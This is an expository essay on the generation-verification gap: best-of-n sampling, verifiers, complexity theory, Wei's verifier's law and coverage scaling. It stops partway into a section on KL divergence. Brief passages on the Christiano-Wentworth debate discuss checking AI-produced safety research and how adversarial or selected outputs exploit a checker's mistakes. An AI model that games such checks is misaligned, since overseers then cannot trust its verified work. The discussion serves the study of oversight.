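# The generation-verification gap as a route past the best human performance

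## The argument in outline

The generation-verification gap is the extent to which checking a solution is easier than producing one. A crossword can take an evening to fill in and a minute to check against the printed answers. Developers train language models, the programs behind chatbots, to predict text that people wrote, one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. This gives a model a human-like prior, meaning that its distribution of outputs resembles what people would produce in the same place. If a model writes what people would write, it is hard to see how it could beat the best of them. One answer is to use the gap by letting the model guess many times and discarding every guess that fails a check.

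### Where imitation stops

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, turned the doubt into a theorem. They assume k experts, each equally likely to answer any given question, and a learner with unlimited data that fits those answers perfectly. The learner then ends up with the average of the experts:

f̄(y|x) = (1/k) · [f₁(y|x) + … + f_k(y|x)]

Here fᵢ(y|x) is the chance that expert i gives answer y to question x. The mixture's expected score is the mean of the experts' expected scores, so a perfect imitator of the group never scores higher on average than its best expert, and usually scores lower. For example, if three experts score 40, 50 and 60 percent, the imitator scores 50.

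A model trained to imitate experts can still outperform them when sampled at low temperature, which is the main subject of the paper by Zhang and colleagues. Sampling at low temperature nearly always selects the model's most likely output. This amounts to a majority vote among the experts, which cancels blunders that only a few of them make. Zhang and colleagues trained chess models on games by players rated no higher than 1000 or 1300, and at very low temperature both models played at about 1500. A third model, trained on games by players rated up to 1500, did not outperform those players. Zhang and colleagues link that failure to a lack of diversity in the data.

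Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, found a larger effect in an artificial world of fictional facts. Each simulated expert knew only a fifth of the facts, yet a model that learned from 100 experts answered over 80 percent of the questions correctly. The experts' errors were independent by design, which makes voting look more effective, and Abreu and colleagues note that real non-experts often share misconceptions. They describe two other ways a model can outperform its individual sources. It can follow whoever knows a topic best, since lawyers, for example, comment on law more than cryptographers do, and it can combine facts from two people into an answer that neither had.

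All of this concerns beating each source, which is much easier than beating the human frontier, the best result any person or group has achieved on a task so far. A chess rating of 1500, for example, is middling for an online player. A majority vote can't find the correct answer to a question that nobody has answered correctly. Joining facts could in principle go further, but this requires a way to tell good combinations from bad ones.

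One can also deny that prediction has a human ceiling, and the training task indeed has no built-in limit at human ability. *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022) reports that models outperform people at the task. Predicting a text can also be harder than writing it. If a web page lists the products of pairs of large primes, each followed by its two factors, the page's author only had to multiply, while a perfect predictor would have to factor. But the absence of a built-in limit is little evidence of what a model of finite size will learn from the task, and no model learns to factor large numbers by reading such lists. Skill at predicting people's answers also doesn't make those answers any better.

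### Guesses, a check and a budget

The argument from the gap adds a verifier to the generator. The generator is the system that produces candidate solutions, in this case a model with a human-like prior. The verifier judges those candidates, and can be a proof checker, a test suite, a measurement, a person or another model.

A four-by-four Sudoku with six digits printed and ten cells empty illustrates both the generator and the verifier. The generator fills the ten cells. The verifier checks that the printed digits are unchanged and that no digit repeats in any row, column or two-by-two block, and it rejects the grid if either check fails. There are 4¹⁰ ways to fill ten cells, a little over a million, and a proper puzzle has one solution, so blind guessing would take about a million tries on average. A human-like prior should greatly reduce that number, because people who write out Sudoku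 solutions rarely put the same digit twice in one row. The generator will still get many grids wrong, but this does little harm if the verifier is sound, meaning that it never passes a wrong candidate. A sound verifier for Sudoku takes only a few lines of code.

Now put a task at the human frontier in place of the puzzle. The argument has three premises:

- **Supply.** The generator sometimes produces a candidate better than the human frontier.
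- **Recognition.** A verifier picks that candidate out when it appears.
- **Budget.** Somebody can afford enough attempts, and enough checks, for it to appear.

If all of these hold, the generator and verifier together will beat the frontier, even if the average attempt is poor. Suppose one attempt in a million succeeds. If an attempt and its check together cost a cent, a success costs about $10,000 on average. If each check instead takes an expert a day, a success takes about 2,700 years of work on average.

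People have made discoveries this way too. In *Terence Tao*, an interview with the mathematician, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel compares the astronomer Johannes Kepler to a language model at high temperature. Kepler tried one relationship after another for about twenty years, some of them bound up with astrology and musical harmony. An early favourite nested the planets' orbits between the five Platonic solids, but it missed Tycho Brahe's observations by about 10 percent. Tao replies that Brahe deserves a good share of the credit, because his observations were ten times more precise than any before them and Kepler could not have found his laws without that extra digit of precision. Tao also thinks that AI has made generating ideas almost effortless, which leaves verification as the bottleneck. In terms of the premises, this means that most of the budget now goes to checks.

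The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to dispute at least one of them. The imitation puzzle is an objection to supply, because a human-like prior may give a truly new idea so small a chance that no budget will reach it. The chance is even smaller on longer problems, where every step has to be right. Training on answers that pass can also reduce supply by narrowing the range of things the model tries.

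Recognition fails when a verifier accepts wrong candidates, and each extra guess is then another chance for a wrong answer to pass. It also fails when a model misjudges its own work, or when nobody can say precisely what a good answer would be. Cindy Wu raised this last problem as an objection to Patel's forecasts of AI that automates AI research. Wu argued that a system can only optimize a metric that someone has defined, and that most of the work is turning a fuzzy goal into a metric that can't be gamed. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, answered that AI research already has checkable proxies, such as a model's prediction error on text held back from training. This is a fair answer for AI research, but it doesn't apply to fields that have no such proxy.

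Slow and expensive checks are a problem for the budget. The essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives the example of a diet of bison and broccoli. Anyone can propose it in seconds, but finding out whether it benefits people in general would take years.

### Three claims that are easy to confuse

"Verification is easier than generation" can mean at least three things. It can mean that, for a given task, checking a solution takes less effort than producing one. It can mean that a particular model is better at judging answers than at producing them, which has to be measured for that model. People also use it as shorthand for the hoped-for outcome, that a system which generates and verifies will exceed all humans. The first two claims don't entail each other, and neither entails the third.

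Sudoku separates them nicely. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, had language models solve 288 four-by-four puzzles and then judge their own solutions. Their measure is the GV-gap, the amount by which a generator's average quality rises when a verifier filters or reweights its outputs:

GV-gap(f, g) = J(f reweighted by g) − J(f)

J is average quality (here, the share of correct grids), f is the generator, and g is the verifier. When a model checks itself, f and g are the same model. The Qwen-2 model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) solved 2.1 percent of the grids, and filtering its own answers lowered that share by a negligible 0.07 points. The 72-billion-parameter version solved 8.8 percent and gained 17 points from filtering. Checking a grid takes equally little work in both cases, so the ease of the task did not guarantee that the model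 would judge well.

The larger model did judge solutions better than it produced them, but filtering only brought it to about 26 percent, on puzzles of a size sold to children. These models date from 2024 and newer ones are much stronger, but the logical point still holds that a model can gain a lot from checking itself and remain far below people.

Models may even be worse at judging work than at producing it. *The Generative AI Paradox* proposes that training a model directly on expert-like outputs can teach it to produce them without teaching it to understand them equally well. In its experiments on text and images, models could outdo people at generation while falling short of them on tests of understanding. In people, understanding almost always comes before the ability to produce, so someone who can write a good proof can normally follow one. This is probably why the claim about effort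 and the claim about judgement sound like the same claim.

Easy verification may not help if correct answers are too hard to generate. As *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* points out about factoring, verifying an answer takes a split second, but finding one is practically impossible. If the number to be factored is the product of two 1000-digit primes, the check is perfectly reliable, but nothing in a human-like prior makes the right 1000-digit number a likely guess, and a wrong guess provides no information about where to look next.

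This matters for the boldest statement of the idea, the "verifier's law" in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, which holds that AI will solve every task that is possible to solve and easy to verify. How plausible the law is depends on what "possible to solve" means. If it means only that a solution exists, the law covers the factoring problem and looks far too strong. If it means that a generator has a workable chance of reaching the solution, the supply premise is already built into the law.

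A system can also outperform all humans without being a good judge of its own work, if something outside the system checks that work. Game-playing programs surpassed the best human players this way, with the rules of the game determining who won. A slow check can be enough if the result is worth the wait, as it was for Kepler.

### Selection, search and training

A check that takes little effort to run can improve results in three main ways. Selection generates many complete candidates and keeps the one the verifier scores highest, leaving the model unchanged. Search checks partial work and directs further attempts to the branches that look promising. Training on the answers that pass changes the model, so that its next round of guesses comes from a better distribution.

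*What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's handbook, describes a common form of the training route, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program judges the model's answers, for instance by running a unit test or checking for an exact match with a known answer. A developer could instead train the model to imitate records of successful searches, without a verifier. *Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal* compares the two approaches at equal compute and data. In its theoretical analysis, methods that use a verifier do better, and their lead widens as the model gets more computation per problem. The result requires that the starting model's correct solutions vary a good deal, and that the scores of its samples do too.

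### Early history, 2021 to 2024

The first systems of this kind were nowhere near the human frontier. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) worked on arithmetic problems that a bright middle-school student could solve. They sampled 100 solutions to each training problem, labelled each one by whether its final answer was right, and trained a second model, the verifier, to predict the label. On new problems they again sampled 100 solutions and returned the one the verifier rated most likely to be correct. This improved accuracy about as much as making the model thirty times larger. With their smaller model, accuracy rose up to 400 samples and then began to fall, which they attributed to wrong solutions that the verifier rated highly. By the time of *V-STaR* (2024), the procedure had a standard name, best-of-k or best-of-n.

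Li, Choi and colleagues (2022) applied the idea to programming contests in *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*. AlphaCode generated a large number of programs for each problem and ran them on the example tests in the problem statement, which only partly check whether a program is correct. It then grouped the programs that passed and submitted at most ten. Over ten simulated contests, each with more than 5,000 participants, its average rank was in the top 54.3 percent, slightly below the middle of the field.

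### From guess-and-check to open problems

Google's later system AlphaEvolve works on problems with no known best answer, such as finding the smallest hexagon that holds eleven unit hexagons. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* calls it a clever form of guess-and-check and credits it with several mathematical and operational innovations. A system like this does not need to generalise, since the aim is only to find one good answer to one open problem.

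By November 2026 AI had solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven mathematical problems that each carry a million-dollar award. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) argues that AI has progressed so quickly in mathematics because the field is fully verifiable. He concedes that this progress has tended to come in the parts of mathematics that involve the most checking, such as finding counterexamples, rather than in building new theories.

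## When checking is easier than producing, and when it is not

### Certificates

Complexity theory, the study of how much computation a problem takes, has an exact version of the idea that checking is easier than producing. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives an example in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026). Suppose someone at Meta has to find 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. There are far too many groups of 300 to try them all, and nobody knows a much faster method. But checking a proposed list of 300 names only requires looking up 44,850 pairs, which a laptop can do almost instantly.

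Theorists call a list like this a certificate. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a certificate that is short and quick to check. Cook (2022), in *The P versus NP Problem*, states the condition in symbols:

w ∈ L ⟺ there is a y such that |y| ≤ |w|ᵏ and R(w, y)

Here w is an instance of the problem (the friendship network), L is the set of instances whose answer is yes, y is the certificate, and R is the check. The bars stand for length and k is a fixed number, so the certificate can't be vastly longer than the instance. The check has to run in polynomial time, meaning its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. The number of steps needed to try everything grows exponentially, which is much faster. For n = 100, n³ is a million, while 2ⁿ has 31 digits.

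P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a program can answer in polynomial time without a certificate. Every problem in P is also in NP, because a checker can ignore the certificate and work out the answer itself. P ≠ NP is the conjecture that some problems in NP are not in P, so they can be checked quickly but not solved quickly. Most complexity theorists believe it, but as of early December 2026 nobody has published a proof.

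The definition is about yes-or-no answers, but it also bears on finding solutions. Suppose the task is to make a logical formula true by setting each of its many variables to true or false. Cook explains how to do this with a fast test for whether a formula can be made true. One can set the first variable to true, test whether the remaining variables can still make the formula true, switch the first to false if they can't, and then move on to the next variable. A formula with 1,000 variables takes about 1,000 tests.

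The definition does not guarantee that a "no" answer has a certificate. It is hard to see, for example, what short document would prove that Facebook has no group of 300 mutual friends. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* points out that someone who reports that a problem has no solution may not have looked hard enough. Some problems do have certificates of infeasibility. For others, a checker can learn more by questioning whoever claims to know the answer.

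### What P ≠ NP would leave open

A proof that P ≠ NP would fall well short of establishing the generation-verification gap, because the conjecture concerns the worst case. Theorists time an algorithm by its slowest input of each length, so a problem can count as hard because of inputs that nobody will ever meet. Cook notes that even if P ≠ NP, every NP problem may have a fast algorithm that works on "most" inputs. The conjecture also concerns how running time grows with input size, so it applies to Sudoku only when grids can be arbitrarily large. A newspaper Sudoku isn't hard in this sense, since there are finitely many nine-by-nine grids and a gigantic table could list the answer to each one.

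A proof that P = NP might change little either, if the algorithm behind it were too slow to use. Basu and Sabin (2026) write in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous to publish* that such a proof would not necessarily break any encryption in practice, and that a proof of P ≠ NP would not rule out shortcuts on the particular problems that today's encryption relies on.

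3-SAT asks whether some setting of n on-off switches meets every demand in a list, where each demand has the form "switch 4 is on, or switch 9 is off, or switch 12 is on". Trying every setting takes 2ⁿ attempts. The exponential time hypothesis says that every algorithm for the problem needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, for some fixed c above zero. In October 2026, OpenAI refuted the hypothesis with an algorithm whose exponent grows only like n·log log n/√(log n) (Computational Complexity, *The Exponential Time Refutation*, 2026). The worst-case gap between finding a solution and checking one is therefore smaller than the hypothesis implied. In *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) says he lowered his confidence in P ≠ NP from 97 to 95 percent at the news, then raised it to 96 when Anthropic and OpenAI proved an algebraic analogue of the conjecture.

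But the new algorithm did not make anyone's scheduling software faster. Szeider (2026), in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that it is plain exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. No computer could hold a larger input.

For at least one task, mathematicians can now prove a gap between checking and producing without assuming P ≠ NP. In November 2026 OpenAI proved that multiplying two n-by-n matrices (square grids of numbers) by the basic operations of arithmetic takes at least n^2.25/2 multiplications or divisions, as Bill Gasarch describes in Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026). Checking a proposed product can take fewer. A well-known method multiplies a random column of numbers by the two matrices in turn, multiplies the same column by the proposed product, and compares the results. This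 takes about 3n² multiplications and almost never accepts a wrong product. With 10,000 rows, the check takes 300 million multiplications, against a proven minimum of 500 million for the product, so the guaranteed gap is less than a factor of two. The schoolbook method takes a trillion, though, and the gap that matters to someone with a limited budget is between the check and the best method they have.

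P ≠ NP also doesn't provide a generator. If anything, it would limit generation, because no fast program could solve every NP problem. Solutions to NP problems are easy to check by definition, whether or not P = NP. A practical proof of P = NP would be far more useful, because a computer could then find a formal proof of any theorem that has one of reasonable length, without a human-like prior to guide it. Even a perfect solver would still need a verifier, though. Cook extends the idea to aeroplane wings, physical theories and music, and observes that in each case the question becomes how well an efficient algorithm can recognise a good result.

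AI systems have begun to find proofs without any such solver. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow admits that he failed to imagine this less than five years earlier, and asks which real-world problems other than codebreaking still need P = NP. An AI system can be very useful without handling the worst case.

Some people read the new proofs as evidence that P ≠ NP. OpenAI's proof that Landau-Siegel zeros do not exist was eight pages long, and the mathematician Ben Green cut it to five. The Chinese outlet 新智元, in *OpenAI破译数论百年悬案* (2026), quotes the number theorist Jared Duker Lichtman as saying that the existence of such proofs strongly suggests P ≠ NP. An expert can check five pages in a few hours, while people had searched for a proof for decades. This is good evidence that checking is easier than producing for human mathematicians, but it seems weak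 as evidence for P ≠ NP, because one theorem is little evidence of how difficulty grows with problem size, and because a machine did find the proof.

### Sorting tasks by the cost of a check

Most work that people want done has to be sorted task by task into what is easier to check and what isn't, because it isn't a yes-or-no question about a string of symbols. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei gives examples of tasks that are much easier to check than to do, tasks that take about as much work to check as to do, and tasks that are harder to check.

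| Group | Task | Producing an answer | Checking one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Much easier to check | Sudoku | Trying many candidates against the rules | Looking over each row, column and block |
| Much easier to check | A website like Instagram | Years of work by a team | A short session of using it |
| About equal | Adding two 900-digit numbers | One pass through the digits | The same pass again |
| About equal | Some data-processing programs | Writing the code | Following someone else's code |
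| Harder to check | An essay full of factual claims | Writing it | Looking up every claim |
| Harder to check | A new diet | One sentence | Years of trials |

The essay is an example of Brandolini's law, an internet adage that refuting nonsense takes ten times as much energy as producing it. If some missed errors are acceptable, the sum can be checked faster by comparing the digit sums of the three numbers (casting out nines), which catches most slips but misses any answer with two digits swapped. How easy the Instagram entry is to check depends on what "works" means. A layperson can see that the photos load but can't tell whether the passwords are safe.

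Doing some of the checking in advance can also move a task from one group to another. Anyone with an answer key can mark a competition problem in a second. A good set of test cases, which the practice site LeetCode uses to mark submissions, lets people judge a program without reading it line by line. Preparation sometimes helps only a little. In Wei's example, the request "Name a Dutch soccer player", a list of famous players would settle many answers but not all.

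Somebody must already have the answer to write an answer key, so the key is useful for training a model on old problems but can't be used to recognise a solution that nobody has found. A test suite can help check new solutions because people can specify what a program must do before anyone has written it.

The producer can also make checking easier. Proving that a large number is prime takes a lot of computation, but *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* notes that the computation can produce a certificate that others can verify quickly. Some optimisation problems also have certificates showing that no better solution exists. For example, a powerful machine might find the best plan for a factory, and a phone could then use the certificate to confirm that it is the best.

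### A law or a tendency

Besides its forecast that AI will solve whatever is possible to solve and easy to verify, the verifier's law makes a claim about training: how readily AI learns a task is proportional to the task's verifiability. Wei breaks verifiability down into five properties:

1. Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. A check takes seconds.
3. Many checks can run at the same time.
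4. The result of a check closely tracks the real quality of the solution.
5. The check can rank solutions to a problem, instead of only passing or failing them.

The argument for the law is that models learn faster when checks are quick and accurate, because a developer can run many training steps and each one provides a lot of information. This is plausible, and it would explain why AI has progressed faster in software than in the physical world.

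Wei's evidence is weaker than the reasoning. Wei says that most AI benchmarks have been easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them, but also that a benchmark without the first four properties would struggle to become popular. If researchers only adopt benchmarks that are easy to check, then the solved ones will be easy to check whatever the cause of AI's success. Looking for tasks that are easy to check but that AI still can't do would be more informative.

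Factoring very large numbers is a counterexample to Wei's law unless the law's fifth property, that a check can rank answers, is required, since a factoring check can't rank wrong guesses. Wei does not require it, because averaging pass-or-fail results over many problems gives a smooth score. But this only works if the model solves some of the problems. If it fails all of a thousand, the average is zero and training has no successes to reinforce.

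3-SAT is a bigger problem for the law because it has all five properties. Checks are instant and exact, and the number of demands met ranks any two settings of the switches. Flipping a coin for each switch meets seven demands in eight on average, provided each demand names three different switches. Johan Håstad proved in the 1990s that, unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can guarantee noticeably more than that on every list, even when some setting meets every demand. Solvers can still do very well on the lists people give them, so this doesn't refute the law as a forecast about useful tasks. But, as with factoring, the forecast depends heavily on what counts as "possible to solve". Wei also gives no measurement to support the word "proportional", and "tendency" seems a better name than "law".

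### Christiano and Wentworth on how common easy checks are

The alignment researchers Paul Christiano and John Wentworth disagree about how many tasks are easy to check. They care about this because if checking is much easier than producing, people could delegate AI safety research to AI systems and check the results.

Christiano holds that checking work is much easier than producing it in virtually every field of research and development. A mediocre theoretical computer scientist can recognise an important new idea without being able to come up with one. Inventing quantum mechanics was much harder than confirming that it explains the known phenomena. Very few people can build a graphics chip, but anyone who can run experiments on one can tell whether it is good. He also notes, though, that judging a machine learning paper may require independent replications, and that software is easier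 to judge when its author supplies explanations and tests.

Wentworth thinks the intuition that checking is easier than producing comes from spending time with problems in NP, whose solutions are easy to check by definition. In his view, P ≠ NP would support the intuition only for problems where checking is easy. The counterexample is about programs that halt, meaning that they finish instead of running forever. Producing one is trivial, since it can just print "hello" and stop. Checking whether any given program halts is impossible in general, as Alan Turing proved in the 1930s. Suppose a program H could always determine this. Then someone could write a program that runs H on its own code and does the opposite of H's output, looping forever if the output is "halts" and stopping if it is "runs forever". H would be wrong about that program, so no such H exists.

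The two halves of the example are not quite the same task, however, because the producer can choose one convenient program while the checker has to handle every program. Christiano's reply uses a pile of sand that must be more than six inches tall. Judging a pile of 6.0000001 inches would take precise instruments, but the customer can ask for a taller one. Similarly, someone who asks for a halting program and receives one that searches for a contradiction in arithmetic can reject it. The checker can use a crude rule and accept only programs with no loops and no calls to themselves or other routines. This rule rejects nearly all useful software, but it is a sound verifier because it never accepts a program that runs forever.

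Others replied that someone who deliberately writes a halting program usually knows why it halts and can supply the reason with the program. Similarly, anyone can make a large number with exactly two prime factors by multiplying two primes. There is no known fast way to confirm that property from the product alone, but someone given the factors can check it by multiplying them and running a quick primality test on each.

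Wentworth answered that if a checker has to work on every possible input, an adversary can look for inputs that fool it, and those won't look like borderline cases. Christiano granted that an attacker can concentrate on one spot while a defender has to cover everything, but argued that checking helps with this too. It is very hard to tell whether code has a security hole, but quite easy to confirm a hole that somebody points out, and AI systems could point them out.

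Another participant objected that confirming and fixing security holes one at a time never shows that none are left. This is again the problem of certifying a "no" answer. A working attack proves that a hole exists, but there may be no comparably short proof that the code is safe.

They also disagreed about what the lack of known counterexamples shows. Wentworth considered it very weak evidence, because people would mostly fail to notice flaws that are too hard to verify. Christiano suggested looking for flaws that take ten or a hundred hours to confirm, which people would notice eventually. He had looked at some entries to a contest for C programs that hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code, and found that laypeople could recognise the tricks fairly quickly once someone pointed them out. This is decent evidence about how easily people can confirm a flaw, but it doesn't show how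 often they would find one unaided.

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth (2024) expects that most objects in an ordinary home are worse than they need to be, in ways their owner didn't notice when buying them. For example, a desk and screen can hold the neck at a bad angle, and the soreness comes hours later with no obvious cause. One commenter objected that this shows only that checking isn't easy. The commenter said that to show checking is no easier than producing, Wentworth would have to argue that building a better fridge from scratch takes less effort than noticing what is wrong with the old one. Wentworth replied that for AI risk, a single property that is both vital and hard to check is enough to block delegation.

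The fridge also came up as a problem outside NP, because Wentworth could not write down a test for which fridge is best by one's own long-term values. Another commenter replied that this isn't a computational problem at all, because nobody has specified what counts as a solution. That seems right. Neither more computing power nor a proof of P = NP would help.

### What a task needs before guessing can work

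Beating a human record requires less of a verifier than safe delegation does, because a record usually has one measure and the verifier can reject good candidates as long as the ones it keeps are good. Christiano's reply about sending things back is enough on this point. But Wentworth's worry about adversaries still applies, because keeping whichever of a million guesses pass a check will also keep guesses that exploit the check's mistakes, even if nobody intended to cheat.

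The task needs a criterion that someone can state before seeing the answer, and a check that is practical to run on every attempt and rarely passes bad work. A check that takes months would rule out most large-scale guessing. The generator also needs a workable chance of producing something that passes. "The best fridge for this household" doesn't qualify because it doesn't specify what "best" means. "A fridge that uses less electricity than any on sale" qualifies because a meter can measure electricity use within days, but the winning fridge may be noisy and too small for the household.

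## Drawing many samples and keeping the best

The more attempts a generator gets, the less reliable each one has to be. The arithmetic is simplest for tasks where an answer is either right or wrong. We assume for now that the verifier accepts every correct answer and rejects every wrong one, so one success among thousands of failures is enough.

### The chance of at least one success

Suppose each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. The chance that at least one succeeds is the remainder:

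pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Pass@k, or coverage, is the chance that at least one of k attempts solves a problem. For a set of problems, it is the share that at least one of k attempts solves. If the chance p that a single attempt succeeds is 1 in 1,000, a thousand attempts give a 63 percent chance of at least one success, and about 3,000 give a 95 percent chance. For any small p, a 95 percent chance takes about 3/p attempts, so a model that is ten times less likely to succeed needs ten times as many.

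In practice nobody knows p, so researchers estimate pass@k from a larger batch of N attempts. They count the correct ones and calculate the chance that k attempts picked at random from the batch include at least one correct attempt. If 2 attempts out of 10 are correct and k is 3, there are 120 ways to pick three attempts and 56 of them miss both correct ones, so the estimate is 1 − 56/120, or 53 percent.

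### Coverage with up to 10,000 attempts

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, measured coverage on five sets of problems. GSM8K and MATH contain maths word problems, with MATH the harder of the two. A third set states maths problems in Lean, a programming language for proofs in which a computer checks every step. CodeContests comes from programming competitions, and SWE-bench Lite asks for fixes to real bugs in open-source software. The models made 10,000 independent attempts at each problem, or 250 for the bug fixes, which cost more to run. Some of the results were:

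| Problems | Model | Coverage, 1 attempt | Coverage, many attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Lite | DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct | 15.9% | 56% (250 attempts) |
| CodeContests | Gemma-2B | 0.02% | 7.1% (10,000 attempts) |
| MATH | Pythia-160M | 0.27% | 57% (10,000 attempts) |
| CodeContests | Pythia, all eight sizes | 0% | 0% (10,000 attempts) |

A weaker model with 250 attempts beat the best system of the time, which fixed 43 percent of the SWE-bench bugs in a single attempt. This comparison somewhat favors the weaker model, because the same tests are used to pick the winning attempt and to score it, and a developer with a new bug usually doesn't have such tests yet. Repeated attempts could also save money. Five attempts by the DeepSeek model fixed more bugs than one attempt by GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the leading models of 2024, at less than a third of the price.

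The MATH result needs more caution. Brown and colleagues checked only the final answer, and Pythia, with just 160 million parameters, probably reached many answers by luck, since ten thousand guesses cover a lot of small whole numbers. They did look for lucky guesses by a stronger model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, by reading 105 of its correct solutions to GSM8K problems. Over 90 percent followed valid steps, which is reassuring about that model on easy problems but is little evidence about Pythia.

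The Pythia models never solved a CodeContests problem. Brown and colleagues suspect that the models' training data contained too little code. After ten thousand failures on a problem, p is probably below 3 in 10,000, though it may not be zero. These failures show that many attempts can't be relied on to make up for a missing skill.

### Why coverage rises slowly

Gemma-2B solved CodeContests problems in 0.02 percent of its attempts. If every problem had that same success rate, 10,000 attempts at each would solve 86 percent of the problems. The measured figure was 7.1 percent.

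The difference arises because problems vary in difficulty. Suppose a model's p is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, depending on the problem. The average p is then one half, and ten attempts at a problem with p = ½ all fail only about one time in a thousand. But the share of all problems still unsolved after k attempts is 1/(k + 1), which is 9 percent after ten attempts. Early attempts solve the easy problems, so later attempts mostly go to hard ones. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, prove that putting the average p into the formula always gives an upper bound on coverage. They also show that coverage levels off at the share of problems for which p is above zero.

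Brown and colleagues found that a power law often described their coverage curves well, though it fitted poorly on the Lean problems:

−log(coverage) ≈ a · k⁻ᵇ

The positive constants a and b depend on the model and the problems. When coverage is high, the left side is close to the share of problems still unsolved. The power law was puzzling at first, because the chance of failure on any single problem falls exponentially, which is much faster. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) proved that the power law appears when the number of problems with success rate near p is proportional to pᵇ⁻¹ for small p, and, under mild conditions, only then. The smaller b is, the larger the share of nearly impossible problems, and the more slowly coverage improves. In the example with p spread evenly from 0 to 1, b is 1. Schaeffer and colleagues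 also tested 128 MATH problems and found that the failure rate fell exponentially on each problem, while the average followed a power law.

The two Gemma figures give a b of about 0.13. If the curve kept that shape, solving half of the CodeContests problems would take around 400 million attempts at each. This is a long extrapolation from two numbers, but it illustrates how quickly returns can diminish.

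The average curve doesn't help someone who wants to solve one particular open problem, because only that problem's p matters, and nobody knows it. A thousand failures in a row would be expected if p were zero, but they would also happen 90 percent of the time if p were 1 in 10,000.

Forecasting has become more practical for sets of problems. On artificial data, Schaeffer and colleagues estimated b with 100 to 10,000 times less computation by first estimating how p varies across problems. *Cheap to Draw, Expensive to Trust* (2026) describes related work that predicts coverage at large k and gives harder questions more of the attempts.

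### When nothing confirms the right answer

Coverage counts a problem as solved if any of the sampled answers is correct, so it overstates what a system without a good verifier can achieve. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's coverage on MATH rose from 82.9 percent with 100 attempts to 98.4 percent with 10,000. Brown and colleagues also tried selecting one answer by majority vote or with a reward model, a model trained to score answers. Over the same range, the largest improvement in accuracy from any of these methods was from 40.5 to 41.4 percent.

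Bay and Yearick explain that voting stops improving because, with more samples, the vote settles on the model's most common answer. If that answer is wrong, extra samples only make it win more reliably. A correct answer that appears once in a thousand attempts would lose the vote, but a proof checker could still identify it.

The same thing happens with newer models on a different task, finding the right point to click on a computer screen. In *ScaleDiag* (2026), using a perfect judge to pick from eight attempts raised accuracy by 5.1 to 11.0 percentage points over a single best guess. Choosing the most central of the eight points without a judge changed accuracy by between −1.4 and +0.3 percentage points. When the single guess was wrong but the eight attempts included a correct point, often only one or two of the eight were correct.

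### When quality comes in degrees

Many records are a matter of degree rather than of right or wrong, such as the fastest program or the tightest packing. For these, the verifier has to rank the candidates, and best-of-n keeps the top one. The benefit depends on how much better the best of n samples is than an average one.

The best of n samples tends to land near the level that only one sample in n exceeds. If quality follows a normal distribution (the bell curve), very few samples lie far above the average, and that level rises slowly. As Sabhapandit (2019), in *Extremes and Records*, derives, it grows roughly as √(2 ln n) standard deviations, where ln is the natural logarithm. At practical sample sizes this expression is too high. It gives 3.0 for 100 samples, where the true expected best is 2.5. *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density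 function* gives a better formula for up to 100 million samples:

expected best ≈ (0.2069 · ln(ln n) + 0.942)⁴

Doubling the number of samples from 100 to 200 raises the expected best from 2.51 to 2.75 standard deviations, according to the values in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*. After 10,000 samples, gaining one more standard deviation takes another 990,000. Making the samples depend on one another doesn't remove this slowdown, because the expected best of n normal samples is at most √(2 ln n) standard deviations even when they aren't independent (Nobel 2023, *Gaussian Extreme Values*).

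The picture changes if the distribution has a heavier tail, meaning that extreme values are more common. The table compares the normal distribution with an exponential one, and with a power law in which the chance of exceeding a value x is proportional to 1/x²:

| Samples | Normal: standard deviations above the average | Exponential: multiples of the average | Power law: multiples of the average |
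|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.5 | 5.2 | 9 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 9.8 | 89 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 | 14.4 | 886 |

Under the power law, a hundred times as many samples gives a best result ten times as good, so it would make sense to keep sampling for as long as the money lasts. Under the normal distribution, most of the benefit comes early. It is hard to know which distribution applies to a given task, because ten thousand samples contain almost no information about what happens one time in a million. Two distributions can look the same in ten thousand samples and still differ greatly in their one-in-a-million results.

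The answer also depends on the scale. If the speed-ups a generator finds follow a power law, their logarithms follow an exponential distribution, so the same results are heavy-tailed when measured as speed-ups but not when measured in orders of magnitude. Some scales also have a maximum. If the best human score on a test is 99 out of 100, no sample can beat it by more than one point.

### How far selection moves a model from its prior

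The outputs that best-of-n keeps follow a different distribution from the model's own. The usual measure of the difference is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. Take each kept output, ask how many times more likely selection has made it, take the logarithm of that ratio, and average over the kept outputs. For best-of-n, many papers give the answer as

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

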